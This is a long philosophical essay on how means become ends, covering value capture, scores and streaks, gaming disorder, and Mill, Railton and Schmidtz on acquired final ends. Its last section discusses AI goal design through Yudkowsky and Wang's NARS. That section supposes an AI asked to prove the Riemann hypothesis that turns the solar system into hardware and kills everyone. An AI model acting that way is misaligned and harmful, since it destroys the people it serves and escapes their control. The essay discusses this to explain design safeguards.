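In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen built on Suits's definition by distinguishing two kinds of player. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for what winning brings. A striving player takes up the goal of winning because she wants the struggle. Henderson explains in *The games we want to be playing* that an achievement player sees no point in a game she is unlikely to win, while a striving player enjoys the attempt.

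Striving play reverses the usual order of means and ends, because the player takes up a goal for the sake of pursuing it. The lawyer works to get the savings, but when she plays chess with her sister, she tries to win because she wants an absorbing hour of chess.

Nguyen argues that people can want something only for the sake of trying to get it, though this may seem impossible. One of his examples is party games such as Twister, in which people twist themselves into awkward positions on a mat until someone falls over. Falling is the funniest part, but only if the player was trying to stay up. Nguyen also imagines a player who finds a strategy guide to a game that he and his wife enjoy. If he cared only about winning, he would read it, but he decides not to because he would start winning easily and they would both be bored.

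These examples are good evidence that striving play exists, but they don't show how common it is or how easily people give up the goal afterwards. Striving play depends on their being able to give it up. The lawyer has to want to capture her sister's king badly enough to concentrate for an hour, then stop wanting it when they put the board away. If she is still angry about the game at breakfast, she has kept the goal after it served its purpose.

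### The city he meant to improve

A goal can also displace the player's purpose before the game ends. One player of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a strategy game about the wars of ancient China, ruled a single city and wanted to make it perfect. His neighbours kept attacking and sabotaging it, and recruiting troops slowed its population growth. He decided he had to conquer the whole map before he could perfect the city, and he did conquer it. In the ending, the people begged his character, now emperor, to improve their terrible conditions. The emperor answered that he must first conquer the rest of Asia to keep them safe.

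The player was outraged, then realised that he had been reasoning the same way. He had already attacked rulers who had never threatened him, on the theory that they might. He had won the game, but he felt that he had lost by his own standards.

He later traced his mistake to treating his territory as a single unit, so that a threat to any border city counted as a threat to all of them. If his cities had formed a square grid, eight out of nine would have been on the border, but only 36 out of a hundred, and he could have improved the other 64 in peace. But he didn't think noticing this would have stopped him, because the border cities would still have been in danger, and he believed he had to deal with that before he could finish anything else.

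He still meant to go back to improving cities after the war, so conquest does not seem to have become a final goal for him. But he wanted complete safety first, and each new border postponed it. This fits Wang's broader definition of goal alienation, in which pursuing the child goal gets in the way of the parent. The game's design may also be partly responsible, because constant fighting did not set back the computer-controlled rulers' own goals. The lawyer could make the same mistake by refusing to resign until her savings covered every possible illness, recession and home repair.

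### A game that takes over the evening

The goal can survive outside the game too. Suppose the lawyer has three free hours each evening. She writes 100 words an hour when she is tired and 150 when she is rested. She takes up online chess with her sister, partly so that she will be fresh enough to write, and half an hour is enough to rest her. Without chess she writes 300 words. With it she writes 375 and has talked to her sister. But she begins to care about her rating and plays strangers after her sister has gone to bed. She now plays for two hours in all, which leaves her one hour to write 150 words.

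She might enjoy the extra games enough to make up for this. But people can want something without liking it, so her urge to play once more doesn't prove that she will enjoy it. Somebody eventually packs away a board game, but an online game can always provide another opponent, and a rating carries over to the next day.

### Other people's numbers

Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for what can happen with a rating. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

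His definition of value capture has three parts. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or that she is still working out. An institution or device presents her with a simpler version of them, usually a number. She adopts that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate her decisions in that part of her life. She may do this willingly, as many people do when they buy a step counter to get themselves moving.

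A person can use a number as a target without value capture. Nguyen imagines wanting to feel less stiff and clumsy after too much time at a laptop, and aiming at a daily step count because "feel better in my body" is hard to act on. After a few months he checks this subgoal against its parent goal by asking himself whether he does feel better, and then keeps, changes or drops the target.

Value capture and subgoal alienation overlap but are not the same. A student who doesn't know what she wants from a legal education and aims for the highest-ranked law school that will take her is a case of value capture, but she never had a parent goal to lose. A lawyer who comes to love drafting contracts for its own sake may have an alienated subgoal, but it didn't come from a scoring system.

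Nguyen also describes *application capture*, in which people keep their values but judge their success by somebody else's number. An academic might say throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of his articles by its citation count and write more like the ones that did well. This is close to surrogation. Asking him what he values would not reveal the problem, because his answer hasn't changed.

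The main evidence in Nguyen's paper comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by *U.S. News & World Report*. Before the rankings, students had to compare schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or serving poor communities, which made many of them think about what they wanted. Espeland and Sauder found that the rankings came to dominate prospective students' online discussions of which school to choose. Most schools also gave up their distinctive missions, because schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost applicants and donations.

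Nguyen accepts that the schools may have been responding to incentives without any change in their values. The students may have been too, since employers also look at rankings. He reports that most students seemed to care about rank directly, but people who spend time discussing law schools online may be unusually interested in rank. Another of his examples involves fewer incentives. The United Nations publishes a ranking of countries by quality of life, along with a long report warning that the ranking is a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments became intensely concerned with their positions although no concrete reward depended on them. The governments may still have wanted the prestige of a high position.

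Nguyen worries less that these values come from outside than that they are standardised. An institution needs measures it can easily apply to everyone, so they leave out whatever is particular to one person's life. Nguyen, as quoted by Ian Leslie, compares these values to a phone's licence agreement, which a customer can accept or refuse but not edit. Someone who adopts a Fitbit's target likewise has no say in what counts as a step.

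### *The Score* and its critics

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why people enjoy scores in games and suffer under them elsewhere. He opens with his own case, which the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Score* also recounts. Nobody told him to care about the ranking of philosophy journals, but his colleagues all talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant publishing in the top journals. After ten years he was so bored by his own work that he nearly left the profession. He then stopped chasing the rankings and wrote about what interested him. His boredom seems to have alerted him to a problem that someone who enjoyed pursuing the rankings might not have noticed.

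Part of his answer is that the points in a good game aren't presented as mattering outside it. Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher* (2026) gives the example of bridge, in which a trick in hearts earns 30 points and one in clubs earns 20, but nobody thinks hearts are worth more outside the game. By contrast, compilers of university rankings present equally arbitrary weightings as facts about quality. Players can also leave a game, while a student who ignores the rankings may lose out on job offers. Rothfeld's favourable review, *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (2026), gives school grades as an example of a score that stifles people.

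The historian David Runciman, whose review Boing Boing quotes, finds the contrast too simple. He thinks arbitrary rules make games both liberating and oppressive. He adds that numbers often replaced something worse, the private codes of "self-serving professors, bishops and dukes", and that university rankings "are corrupting because they are useful". A student whose family knows no lawyers can't find out over dinner which law schools the big firms respect, but she can look at a ranking. The ranking is a good means for her, and the more it helps her, the more reason she has to keep consulting it.

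After Runciman's objection, the clearest remaining difference between games and institutional scores is that people are free to quit games. This difference explains why people comply with scores at work, but not why they come to care about them. Nguyen's Fitbit wearers could have left their wristbands at home, and some chess players care about their ratings for life even though they are free to quit.

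In Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering*, a piece linked to the book, Nguyen goes further and calls value capture "the new bad faith", after the existentialists' term for pretending to have no choice. This is hard to reconcile with his guess that the Fitbit wearers never made a decision, unless people can hide from a choice without noticing. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, questions the book's comparison of games with metrics and points out that its subtitle promises to tell readers how to stop playing somebody else's game. Near the end of the book, however, Nguyen admits that this is "incredibly hard" and that he has no great answer.

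### Counting steps

Nguyen's cases are anecdotes and observations, so they can't show what difference a score makes. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (Etkin, 2016) tested this in six experiments by showing some people a running count of what they had done.

| Activity | People | Amount done (with a count; without) | Enjoyment out of 7 (with a count; without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring shapes for ten minutes | 105 | 8.7; 6.9 shapes | 4.6; 5.1 |
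| Walking for a day, with a choice of pedometer | 91 | More steps with a count | 4.8; 5.3 |
| Walking for a day | 100 | More steps with a count | 4.5; 5.2 |
| Reading for eight minutes | 310 | 16.1; 13.4 pages | 5.2; 6.0 when nobody called reading fun or useful |
| Reading for eight minutes, some while remembering a number | 236 | 12.6; 10.6 pages without the number | 5.3; 5.6 |
| Reading for eight minutes, with an optional count | 66 | 16.7; 14.4 pages | 4.7; 5.4 |

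In the first walking experiment, students came to the laboratory in the morning and returned in the late afternoon. Etkin offered one group a pedometer, and all but four accepted. The control group wore pedometers with the lids taped shut and believed they were only testing how comfortable they were to wear. Students who could see their steps walked more but said they enjoyed walking less. In the second walking experiment, some students were free to ignore the count. About 71 per cent of them looked anyway, and the group as a whole enjoyed walking no more than students whom Etkin had asked to look.

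Etkin analysed the logarithms of the step counts. Converted back to steps, the averages in the first walking experiment are about 2,900 for people who could see their count and 1,100 for those who couldn't, a suspiciously large difference. The spread in the control group implies that some of the taped pedometers recorded fewer than 200 steps in a whole day. Some people may not have worn them properly, though nearly everyone said they had. The effect on enjoyment doesn't depend on these readings. It appeared in all six experiments, though in two it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

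Having a count that day helped people whose aim in walking was health, but hurt those whose aim was pleasure. The colouring experiment shows the loss more directly, because independent judges rated drawings by people with a counter as less creative, at 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.0 for those without one. The page counts are harder to interpret, since turning more pages doesn't mean taking more in.

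Etkin also tested what people did once the count was gone. In one experiment, everyone read for two more minutes without it, and people who had previously seen a count read 3.8 pages, compared with 4.2 for the rest. In the smallest experiment, 9 of the people who had been able to check a count (about 27 per cent) chose to go on reading, compared with 16 of the others (48 per cent). With numbers this small, chance could account for much of the difference.

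Etkin thinks that counting makes a pleasure feel like work. She argues that people had not simply acquired a goal of reading as much as possible, because then they would have read more when they had the chance. But a reader who had started to care about the page count might also lose interest once the count was no longer visible. The experiment can't distinguish a reader who has stopped enjoying the book from one who has started reading to raise the page count.

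The harm may also be limited to people who did not already have a target. In another study, of 300 readers, Etkin told half of them to read as many pages as possible. Counting pages reduced enjoyment among those without this goal and, if anything, increased it among those who had it. People who buy step counters often have a goal. In *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024) found that people prefer to track behaviour they consider important and controllable. Results from students who coloured fish for ten minutes in a laboratory may therefore not apply well to these buyers.

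### Keeping a streak

A streak is a count of consecutive repetitions, so a single lapse resets it to zero. The marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks because an acquaintance stopped bothering with something he had been tracking. According to a University of Delaware article, he told them it no longer seemed important because he had forgotten to record it the week before.

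Silverman and Barasch (2022), in *On or Off Track*, report seven studies of people whose app showed either an intact or a broken streak. The studies had more than 4,000 participants in total, according to their summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*. In one study, everyone did four strength exercises, but the app told some people that it hadn't logged the fourth. Everyone then chose between another strength exercise and a different kind of exercise. About 66 per cent of people with an intact streak chose strength again, compared with 58 per cent of those with a broken one. Both groups knew they had done all four exercises, so they differed only in what the app had recorded.

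In another study, people answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian. When the app drew attention to their streak of Portuguese, people who had kept it up were more likely to continue, and people who had broken it were less likely to. A broken streak put people off more when they blamed themselves, and less when they had a way to repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

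Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a streak becomes a goal in itself. Barasch told Carrier Management (2026) that a streak "has no real value in the world, but it has real psychological value". In this respect a streak resembles a medium such as points, except that points can be exchanged for rewards such as ice cream.

Most of the studies used simulated apps and measured what people did next, not whether anyone learned less Portuguese. A person who switches from strength exercises to another kind is also still exercising. But a streak could harm the aim behind it. If the lawyer has practised French for 99 days and then misses one, she loses her whole streak but only about 1 per cent of her practice. If she then gives up, she abandons her French over a lapse that hardly affected it. An intact streak can also mislead her if she keeps it going by doing the easiest lesson at midnight.

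The journalist Chloë Hamilton interviewed people with long streaks and described them on a Charles Schwab podcast. Some had begun with an activity they wanted to do every day but soon focused on the streak. Others still enjoyed the activity. Scientific American mentions Meg Roh, who surfed every day for seven years, through illness, storms and nightfall. She may have come to want the feat as well as the pleasure of surfing, so her streak doesn't show that one displaced the other.

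Streaks can affect paid work in a similar way. In *The motivating power of streaks*, Mehr, Silverman and colleagues (2025) found that people persisted longer when their pay rose with each consecutive task than when they received a larger, steady rate. They argue that rising pay made people more committed to earning as much as possible. If so, people did more work at a lower rate because they were more committed to making money.

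### Gaming disorder

A small minority of people play video games in a way that seriously damages their lives. The World Health Organization included *gaming disorder* in the latest edition of its classification of diseases, which took effect in 2022. Its description has three features:

- The person has impaired control over when, how long or how often she plays.
- She gives gaming increasing priority, until it takes precedence over her other interests and daily activities.
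- She continues or plays even more despite negative consequences.

The pattern must also cause significant impairment, for instance in family life, education or work, and normally last at least a year. Long hours of play alone are not enough for a diagnosis, so someone who plays all weekend, enjoys it and keeps up with the rest of her life does not have the disorder.

Prevalence is hard to estimate, because most surveys use questionnaires rather than clinical interviews and the questionnaires differ. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Matthew Stevens and colleagues combined 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated prevalence at about 3 per cent. When they kept only the studies with more rigorous sampling, the estimate fell to about 2 per cent.

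The second criterion sounds like subgoal alienation, but the diagnosis doesn't require that the person took up gaming for some other purpose. Even if she did, researchers disagree about whether she has lost that purpose. Some see heavy play as the source of the harm. Others, such as Daniel Kardefelt-Winther, have argued that people often play heavily to cope with loneliness, depression or a life that is going badly. In that case gaming is still a means to relief, though perhaps a poor one. The American Psychiatric Association's proposed criteria complicate the matter by listing play to escape a bad mood as a symptom.

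In 2017 researchers led by Espen Aarseth objected to the WHO's plans. They thought that the evidence was weak, the criteria borrowed too much from drug addiction, and a diagnosis could stigmatise ordinary players. Supporters replied that clinics were already seeing people who needed treatment, and that a recognised diagnosis would help them get it.

Studies that follow people over time support parts of both views. Douglas Gentile and colleagues (2011) followed about 3,000 schoolchildren in Singapore for two years. Impulsiveness and poor social skills seemed to come before problem gaming, while depression, anxiety and worse marks seemed to follow it. Netta Weinstein and colleagues (2017) recruited 5,777 American adults and questioned them again six months later. People who felt little competence, freedom or connection to others tended to develop more symptoms of problem gaming, and people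 with more symptoms tended to feel less of all three later. The study found no direct effect of the symptoms on health. Both studies relied on questionnaires, and neither could assign people to play more or less.

The two accounts can be true of the same person at different times. A man who loses his job might play every night because nothing else takes his mind off the loss, then miss interviews because he has been up until four. The difference matters for treatment, because taking the game away from someone who relies on it to cope could leave him worse off. If he finds work and his mood lifts but he still can't stop, relief no longer explains his playing well.

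## When it is good for a means to become an end

In *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that virtue can become part of a person's happiness, as money does for the miser. People first want to be honest or generous because it brings them pleasure or spares them pain, and after years of this they want it for its own sake. Mill is glad of this change because he thinks life would offer few pleasures if nothing that people first wanted as a means could become a pleasure in itself. He adds that the acquired pleasures can last longer than the ones people are born with and fill more of a life.

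Mill argues that a love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to other people, while a love of virtue does them good. He would therefore have people cultivate the love of virtue as far as they can, and tolerate the other acquired desires until they do more harm than good to the general happiness. On this view, it doesn't matter that an end began as a means. A miser who cheats nobody and enjoys his savings hasn't gone very wrong by this standard, so anyone who thinks he has wasted his life needs a different one.

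Allport also thought that most adult motives began as means to something else, and that this is how people come to have motives of their own rather than a child's. He described a musician who mastered his instrument because someone had sneered at his playing, and who still loves it long after anyone would sneer. He also described a mother who doesn't want her baby and at first looks after him only for fear of the neighbours and the law. She comes to love him by looking after him, and she stands by him even if he grows up to disgrace himself and drain her savings. Her devotion is a case of functional autonomy that we wouldn't call a malfunction.

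In *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his book, Wang adds art, music and recreational games, which he thinks usually served other ends before people did them for fun. He also notes that many high achievers in science, sport and business enjoy the work itself rather than treating it as a way to get money or fame. His history of art is conjecture, though, and someone who enjoys a song today probably never had another use for it. High achievers may also love their work because they are good at it. These examples show that an end can be worth having even if it began as a means, but not how often the change is for the better, because all three writers mostly picked cases that turned out well.

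Suppose a man took up the cello at eleven because his friends were in the school orchestra. At eighteen he had no idea what to do with his life and badly wanted something to care about, so he went to music college. He is now forty, plays in a quartet, and loves the cello more than almost anything.

### Happiness and tennis

A stronger argument for letting a means become an end is that some goals are hard to reach any other way. The usual example is happiness. Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that the only happy people are those who have their minds on something other than their own happiness, such as an art or the welfare of others. Sidgwick called this the paradox of hedonism. Peter Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a hedonist whose only ultimate aim is his own happiness. He notices that some people who care less about being happy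 are happier than he is.

The evidence is mixed on whether wanting to be happy makes people less happy. Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) had some people read a made-up article praising happiness before a cheerful film, and the film left them less happy than other viewers. But when Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) compared several countries, people who were keener to be happy were worse off only in the United States. In Russia and East Asia they were better off, possibly because people there are more likely to look for happiness in company.

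Railton also gives the simpler case of a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he can't play his best. A professional advises him to think less about his results and devote himself to the game. He works at this, comes to enjoy the play for its own sake, and plays better. He hasn't hidden from himself that he wants to win, and he would have given up this approach if his tennis had suffered.

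Railton's *sophisticated hedonist* wants the happiest life available to him, but he doesn't choose each action by asking how happy it will make him. If the happiest people he knows are loyal friends, he tries to become a loyal friend. Seeming loyal wouldn't be enough, because their happiness comes from being loyal.

This can mean accepting some bad decisions. Suppose playing for love gives the cellist 10 units of happiness a week for 50 weeks. His devotion also leads him to rehearse in five weeks when a holiday would have been better, and he loses 8 units each time, so his total for the year is 500 − 40 = 460. If he instead worked out every week what would make him happiest, he would take those holidays but enjoy his playing less. At 7 units a week, his total would be 350. He is happier overall with the five mistakes, because he could avoid them only by becoming the kind of person who calculates.

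Railton uses the same structure to defend consequentialism, the moral theory that the right action is the one with the best results overall. He compares two husbands. John looks after his wife, Anne, because people should help where they are best placed to, and he knows her needs better than anyone else. Anne might well be hurt to hear this. Juan looks after Linda because he loves her. If a friend asks why he doesn't help needier people instead, he answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that nobody could if everyone were always asking who needed help most. Juan could be a *sophisticated consequentialist*. He seldom acts to produce the best results, but he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible.

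Railton accepts that Juan will sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing. Juan and Linda live apart and usually meet every other week, but once, when she is low, he pays for an extra trip to see her. Railton is willing to suppose that the fare would have done more good if Juan had given it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which makes the trip wrong. But a Juan who would have stayed at home might be more cynical and self-centred, and do less good over his lifetime.

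Railton uses "alienation" to mean estrangement from the people and projects one cares about, which is nearly the opposite of Goertzel's sense. John is alienated because he focuses too much on his parent goal.

### Wanting something on a condition

Railton argues that the cellist can value playing for its own sake even if he would give up the cello should it make him miserable. Someone who concludes that he only ever wanted happiness confuses the strength of a commitment with its structure. A father can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, although in a conflict at least one of them must give way. The test is whether the cellist's commitment gives him reasons directly. He practises a difficult passage because he wants to play it well, and he doesn't need to think about his happiness to get started.

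Christine Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) separates the question of whether something is good as an end or only as a means from the question of whether it is good unconditionally or only under certain conditions. Philosophers often treat these as one question. Music might be good only if someone enjoys it and still not be a mere means to enjoyment. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss similar arguments by other philosophers, including Shelly Kagan, who gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A collector can treasure the pen for its own sake, with no plan to write with it or sell it, even though she wouldn't want it if someone else had used it instead.

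The condition also affects how the cellist would behave. Suppose he could be slightly happier as a wine merchant. If the cello were only a means to happiness, he would switch as soon as he found out. Railton's kind of devotee doesn't make such comparisons, but after two or three miserable years he would ask himself whether to stop. Someone with an alienated subgoal, who wants happiness as much as ever, might carry on for twenty. So a person can value an activity for its own sake and still reconsider it when it makes him miserable.

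Critics object that the condition can spoil a relationship even if nobody thinks about it. In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley (1995) argue that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so Railton can't solve the problem just by giving people warmer motives. Imagine a man who is fond of a colleague and never thinks about his career when they are together, but who would drop her if she stopped being useful to it. She could reasonably say that he isn't her friend. Railton partly anticipates this objection, since he grants that what a commitment depends on matters. Juan's love depends on his wanting to live decently, which Linda may value in him.

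The objection has less force against the cellist because a cello, unlike a friend, can't be let down. Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *The Alienation Objection*, sees no deep moral error in regarding a hobby as only a means to happiness or company, but he thinks that would be the wrong attitude to a friend. Visiting someone in hospital out of concern for him is more appropriate, and more useful, than visiting him to increase the world's well-being. A career in music probably falls between a hobby and a friendship, since a serious musician may think the music deserves devotion whether or not it makes anyone happy.

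A harder problem for Railton is whether people can keep to the condition. The players in the fishing game became less sensitive to better offers as they got closer to filling their nets, and a cellist who has played for thirty years might be just as bad at noticing that he ought to stop. Railton concedes that a sophisticated hedonist can only try to meet the condition. He also allows that the happiest lives may belong to people who would knowingly turn down a happier life for something else. A hedonist who believed this would have a hedonistic reason to stop being a hedonist. If he succeeded, he could no longer use his old goal to judge when to turn back.

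### Choosing something to care about

The cellist chose music because he wanted something to love, not because he already loved it above everything else. In *Choosing Ends* (2008, revised from a 1994 article), David Schmidtz calls an aim like this a *maieutic end*, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which, and settles on surgery.

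Schmidtz uses the idea to answer an old puzzle about how anyone can have a reason to choose a final end. People justify a means by the end it serves, but a final end serves nothing further, so there seems to be no reason to choose it. He replies that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. He says he loves to write, and may have known when he began to develop the taste that good things happen to academics who love writing. It doesn't follow that he writes for his career. If he did, he could hardly still want to write after he retired.

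Unlike an ordinary parent goal, a maieutic end can also go away without removing the reason to pursue what it led to. If Kate became a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have no reason left to operate. But her wish to settle on a career goes away because she has satisfied it, and the cellist's wish at eighteen went away for the same reason. His devotion has lasted longer than the aim that produced it, as in subgoal alienation, but only because he achieved that aim.

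Schmidtz considers the objection that Kate may go on wanting things to live for in general, in which case surgery could still be a means to that. He answers with the example of her marriage. Suppose she married partly because she wanted someone to love, and her husband then dies in a car accident. If he had been a means of having someone to love, she could look for someone else. She can't, at least not for a long time, because she has come to love him in particular. The cellist would be in a similar position if he lost the use of his hand, and a friend who suggested pottery would have misunderstood what he had lost.

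This account explains why it can be rational to acquire a final end, but it gives only loose guidance about which one. Schmidtz suggests looking for something that feels important, suits the person's abilities and is hard enough to absorb her. People who build model ships, for example, would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. When no option stands out, he thinks it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, since waiting also has drawbacks.

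The lawyer, by contrast, took her job to pay for a novel, so she already had something to care about and wasn't looking for more. Schmidtz allows that an end can be rational even if the person never chose it, as long as acquiring it served an end she had at the time. If she was already losing interest in the novel and needed something to replace it, her growing devotion to law might qualify. It is much harder to see what she gained if the job itself displaced the novel.

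In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Harry Frankfurt argued that final ends are useful even though people don't pursue them for their usefulness. On the familiar view, a means gets its value from the end, so what matters about an end is reaching it. Frankfurt thought that people also need worthwhile things to do, and that without final ends nothing would be worth doing as a means. An end can therefore be valuable partly because of the work it calls for. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagined someone who can bring about a great benefit by pressing a button. He thought a life devoted to that benefit would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied activity. The cellist would lose most of his scales, rehearsals and arguments about tempo if a button produced perfect performances.

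But nobody can start caring about something just because it would be useful to care. At eighteen, the cellist could choose to enrol and practise, but he had to wait to see whether he would come to care. Frankfurt also held that a person can't decide what to care about unless he already cares about some things. Schmidtz broadly agrees but adds that these early concerns needn't be permanent, and compares them to a launching pad. The cellist's friendships at school might have been one of these early concerns.

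Frankfurt's argument seems to apply to the miser too. Collecting money gives him direction, plenty to do and no prospect of finishing. In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt says that love needn't be a response to value its object already has, since people come to value things because they love them. If so, the miser's love gives his coins that kind of value too. Susan Wolf disagrees. According to *Meaningfulness and kinds of normative reasons* (2012), she thinks an activity is meaningful when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Music can meet both conditions, but a heap of unspent money probably can't. In her Tanner Lectures, Wolf (2007) treats meaning as a kind of value separate from happiness and morality, so a contented, harmless miser could still lack it.

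### Three standards for a loss

People who call subgoal alienation a loss could have any of three standards in mind:

- **Unserved goal:** the person still holds the parent goal, and the new end keeps her from serving it.
- **Reflection:** she would reject the new end if she thought about it carefully.
- **Well-being:** her life goes worse than it would have gone without the new end.

To apply them, suppose the miser no longer wants anything money can buy and would defend his way of life. The cellist practises alone for five hours a day and is often on tour. He took up the cello because he wanted friends, and he still wants them, but he hardly sees them. The well-paid worker is the lawyer who, like the people Goertzel knew, has lost interest in her novel.

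| | Unserved goal | Reflection | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miser | No loss | Probably no loss | Loss, unless contentment is all that counts |
| Cellist | Loss | No loss | Probably no loss |
| Lawyer | No loss | Unclear | Depends on the life she would have had |

The unserved-goal standard gives the oddest results. It counts a loss only for the cellist, whom many people would admire, and none for the two people they would be more likely to pity. One reason is that it counts what a person loses by taking on a new end but not what she gains. It also stops applying once she no longer cares about the old goal, so the more completely the new end displaces the old one, the less loss the standard counts. By this standard, the new partner who still wants to write has suffered a loss, but she could end it by ceasing to care about the novel.

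The reflection standard has the advantage of leaving the decision to the person concerned. Railton thinks autonomy requires people to examine even their deepest commitments, because many people formed theirs young and in a particular family or class. They need not examine them all at once. But someone who examines her goals has to judge them by what she cares about now. Schmidtz describes a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. He would approve of his life however much he reflected on it.

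We can't tell whether such a change is good by asking what the person would have thought of it beforehand. In her first year, the lawyer would have been appalled to hear that she would give up writing to work on contracts. But the mother in Allport's example would have been just as appalled, in the first month, to hear that she would spend her life on a child she didn't want. Deferring to earlier selves would rule out good changes as well as bad ones.

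Only the well-being standard weighs what a person gains against what she loses, so it comes closest to what people usually mean by a loss. It is also the hardest to apply. If only pleasure counts, a contented miser has lost nothing unless he would have enjoyed another life more, but by Wolf's account of meaning, he has probably missed something important. Schmidtz's grand master may be as satisfied as he can be, yet have less to live for than he could have had, and if he tires of chess he will have nothing. Schmidtz does not generalise from this. He mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no wife, children, job, hobbies or home, and who lived to 83 and published about fifteen hundred papers.

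The comparison also requires knowing how a life that never happened would have gone. Goertzel called his acquaintances' jobs unrewarding, which suggests that they were worse off, but he was judging from outside. The lawyer can find out a little more by taking three months' leave and writing every day. She may be rusty, and three months is short, so a bad start wouldn't prove much. If the writing went well and she was still glad to get back to her contracts, it would be hard to argue that the job had deprived her of something she needed.

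## Whether more memory and processing power would protect an agent

Like everyone else, the lawyer doesn't have time to reconsider her job every morning. She would have to remember why she took it, find out whether it still helped with the novel, and compare it with everything else she could be doing. An artificial agent with enough memory and computing power might be able to reconsider its subgoals this often. Yudkowsky argued that an agent of the right design would lose track of its final goals less often as it became more intelligent. Wang thinks every intelligent agent will lose track of them to some extent.

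### Subgoals as predictions

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* proposes a design in which an agent values a subgoal only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to the final goal. A lawyer with this kind of mind would be the perfectly consistent planner described earlier, who quits once the job no longer leads to anything she wants. Yudkowsky compares a subgoal that defeats its own final goal to putting on shoes before socks, a planning mistake that the agent itself would want to correct.

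Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that someone asks to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. It turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone, including the person who wanted the answer. The AI might do this because it didn't look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky suggests giving it warning signs that take little computation to check, such as how many grams of matter an action will affect, so it can recognize when to examine the consequences more thoroughly. The AI might also be acting on an outdated subgoal, if its plans had changed but it hadn't yet updated everything derived from them. To prevent this, it could trace each subgoal back to a final goal before acting.

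Habits are another danger. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks an AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks. One day he asks at 7:13, and the AI, used to starting with "six", answers 6:13. Yudkowsky chose a mistake no person would make because he suspected that people imagine their own weaknesses in machines. His remedy is to record where each shortcut came from, so that the agent can drop it as soon as the subgoal behind it lapses. In the earlier example, the lawyer spent seven pointless Saturdays at the office before her habit wore off. If she had recorded that she went in for the extra pay, and wanted the pay only for the novel, she could have stayed home on the first of those Saturdays.

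These safeguards depend on complete updating. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considers an agent that has permanently achieved its only goal, so every action is now equally worthless to it. It might stop, act at random, or pursue a subgoal that an incomplete update had left marked as valid. The last would resemble the person who keeps saving after they have enough for the novel.

His argument also doesn't cover every kind of artificial agent. He dismissed the worry that an AI might come to find curiosity more interesting than the purpose it served, because he thought that only minds like ours let pleasurable feedback strengthen one thought until it overthrows the rest, though he mentioned neural networks as another kind of system where feedback could do this. Today's language models are neural networks, and developers train them partly with rewards.

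### Wang's reply

In an ordinary computer program, a subroutine stops when the routine that called it stops. *The self-organization of goals* explains that in Wang's system NARS, a derived goal can continue after the original goal stops. When NARS derives a goal, it first adjusts a number that measures how desirable the outcome is, based on all the goals it has considered so far. It pursues the outcome only if this number is high enough, and from then on it treats the new goal independently of the original.

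Wang gives three reasons for designing an agent this way. First, remembering how every goal arose and consulting that history each time would be very inefficient and perhaps impossible. Second, a subgoal may be worth keeping after its parent has gone, because other goals need it or will need it later, or because the parent is only dormant. Third, an agent never knows enough to be sure that a subgoal will help. It may believe that B is a step toward A and then find that achieving B has made A impossible. Wang thinks an agent restricted to subgoals it could prove safe would have no intelligence at all.

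The first reason gets weaker as memory becomes more plentiful. Suppose an agent has 1,000 subgoals, each of which rests on three beliefs, each of those on three more, and so on for four levels. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 beliefs for each subgoal, or 120,000 altogether. Rechecking all of them before every decision would be slow, but the agent can also keep an index from each belief to whatever depends on it. When it finds that a belief is false, it can reach the affected subgoal by following at most four links. A real mind's beliefs would be far more tangled than this, and a more powerful agent would probably have more goals to keep track of, but even a partial record is better than none.

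More memory also deals with part of the second reason, since the agent can record several parent goals for the same subgoal. The lawyer's savings might serve both the novel and her mother's rent. Uses that nobody has thought of yet are harder to account for. The lawyer has good reason to keep some savings after giving up the novel, because money is likely to be useful for something. But almost anything might be useful later, including the job, so the agent still has to estimate how likely a future use is and what it would lose by waiting.

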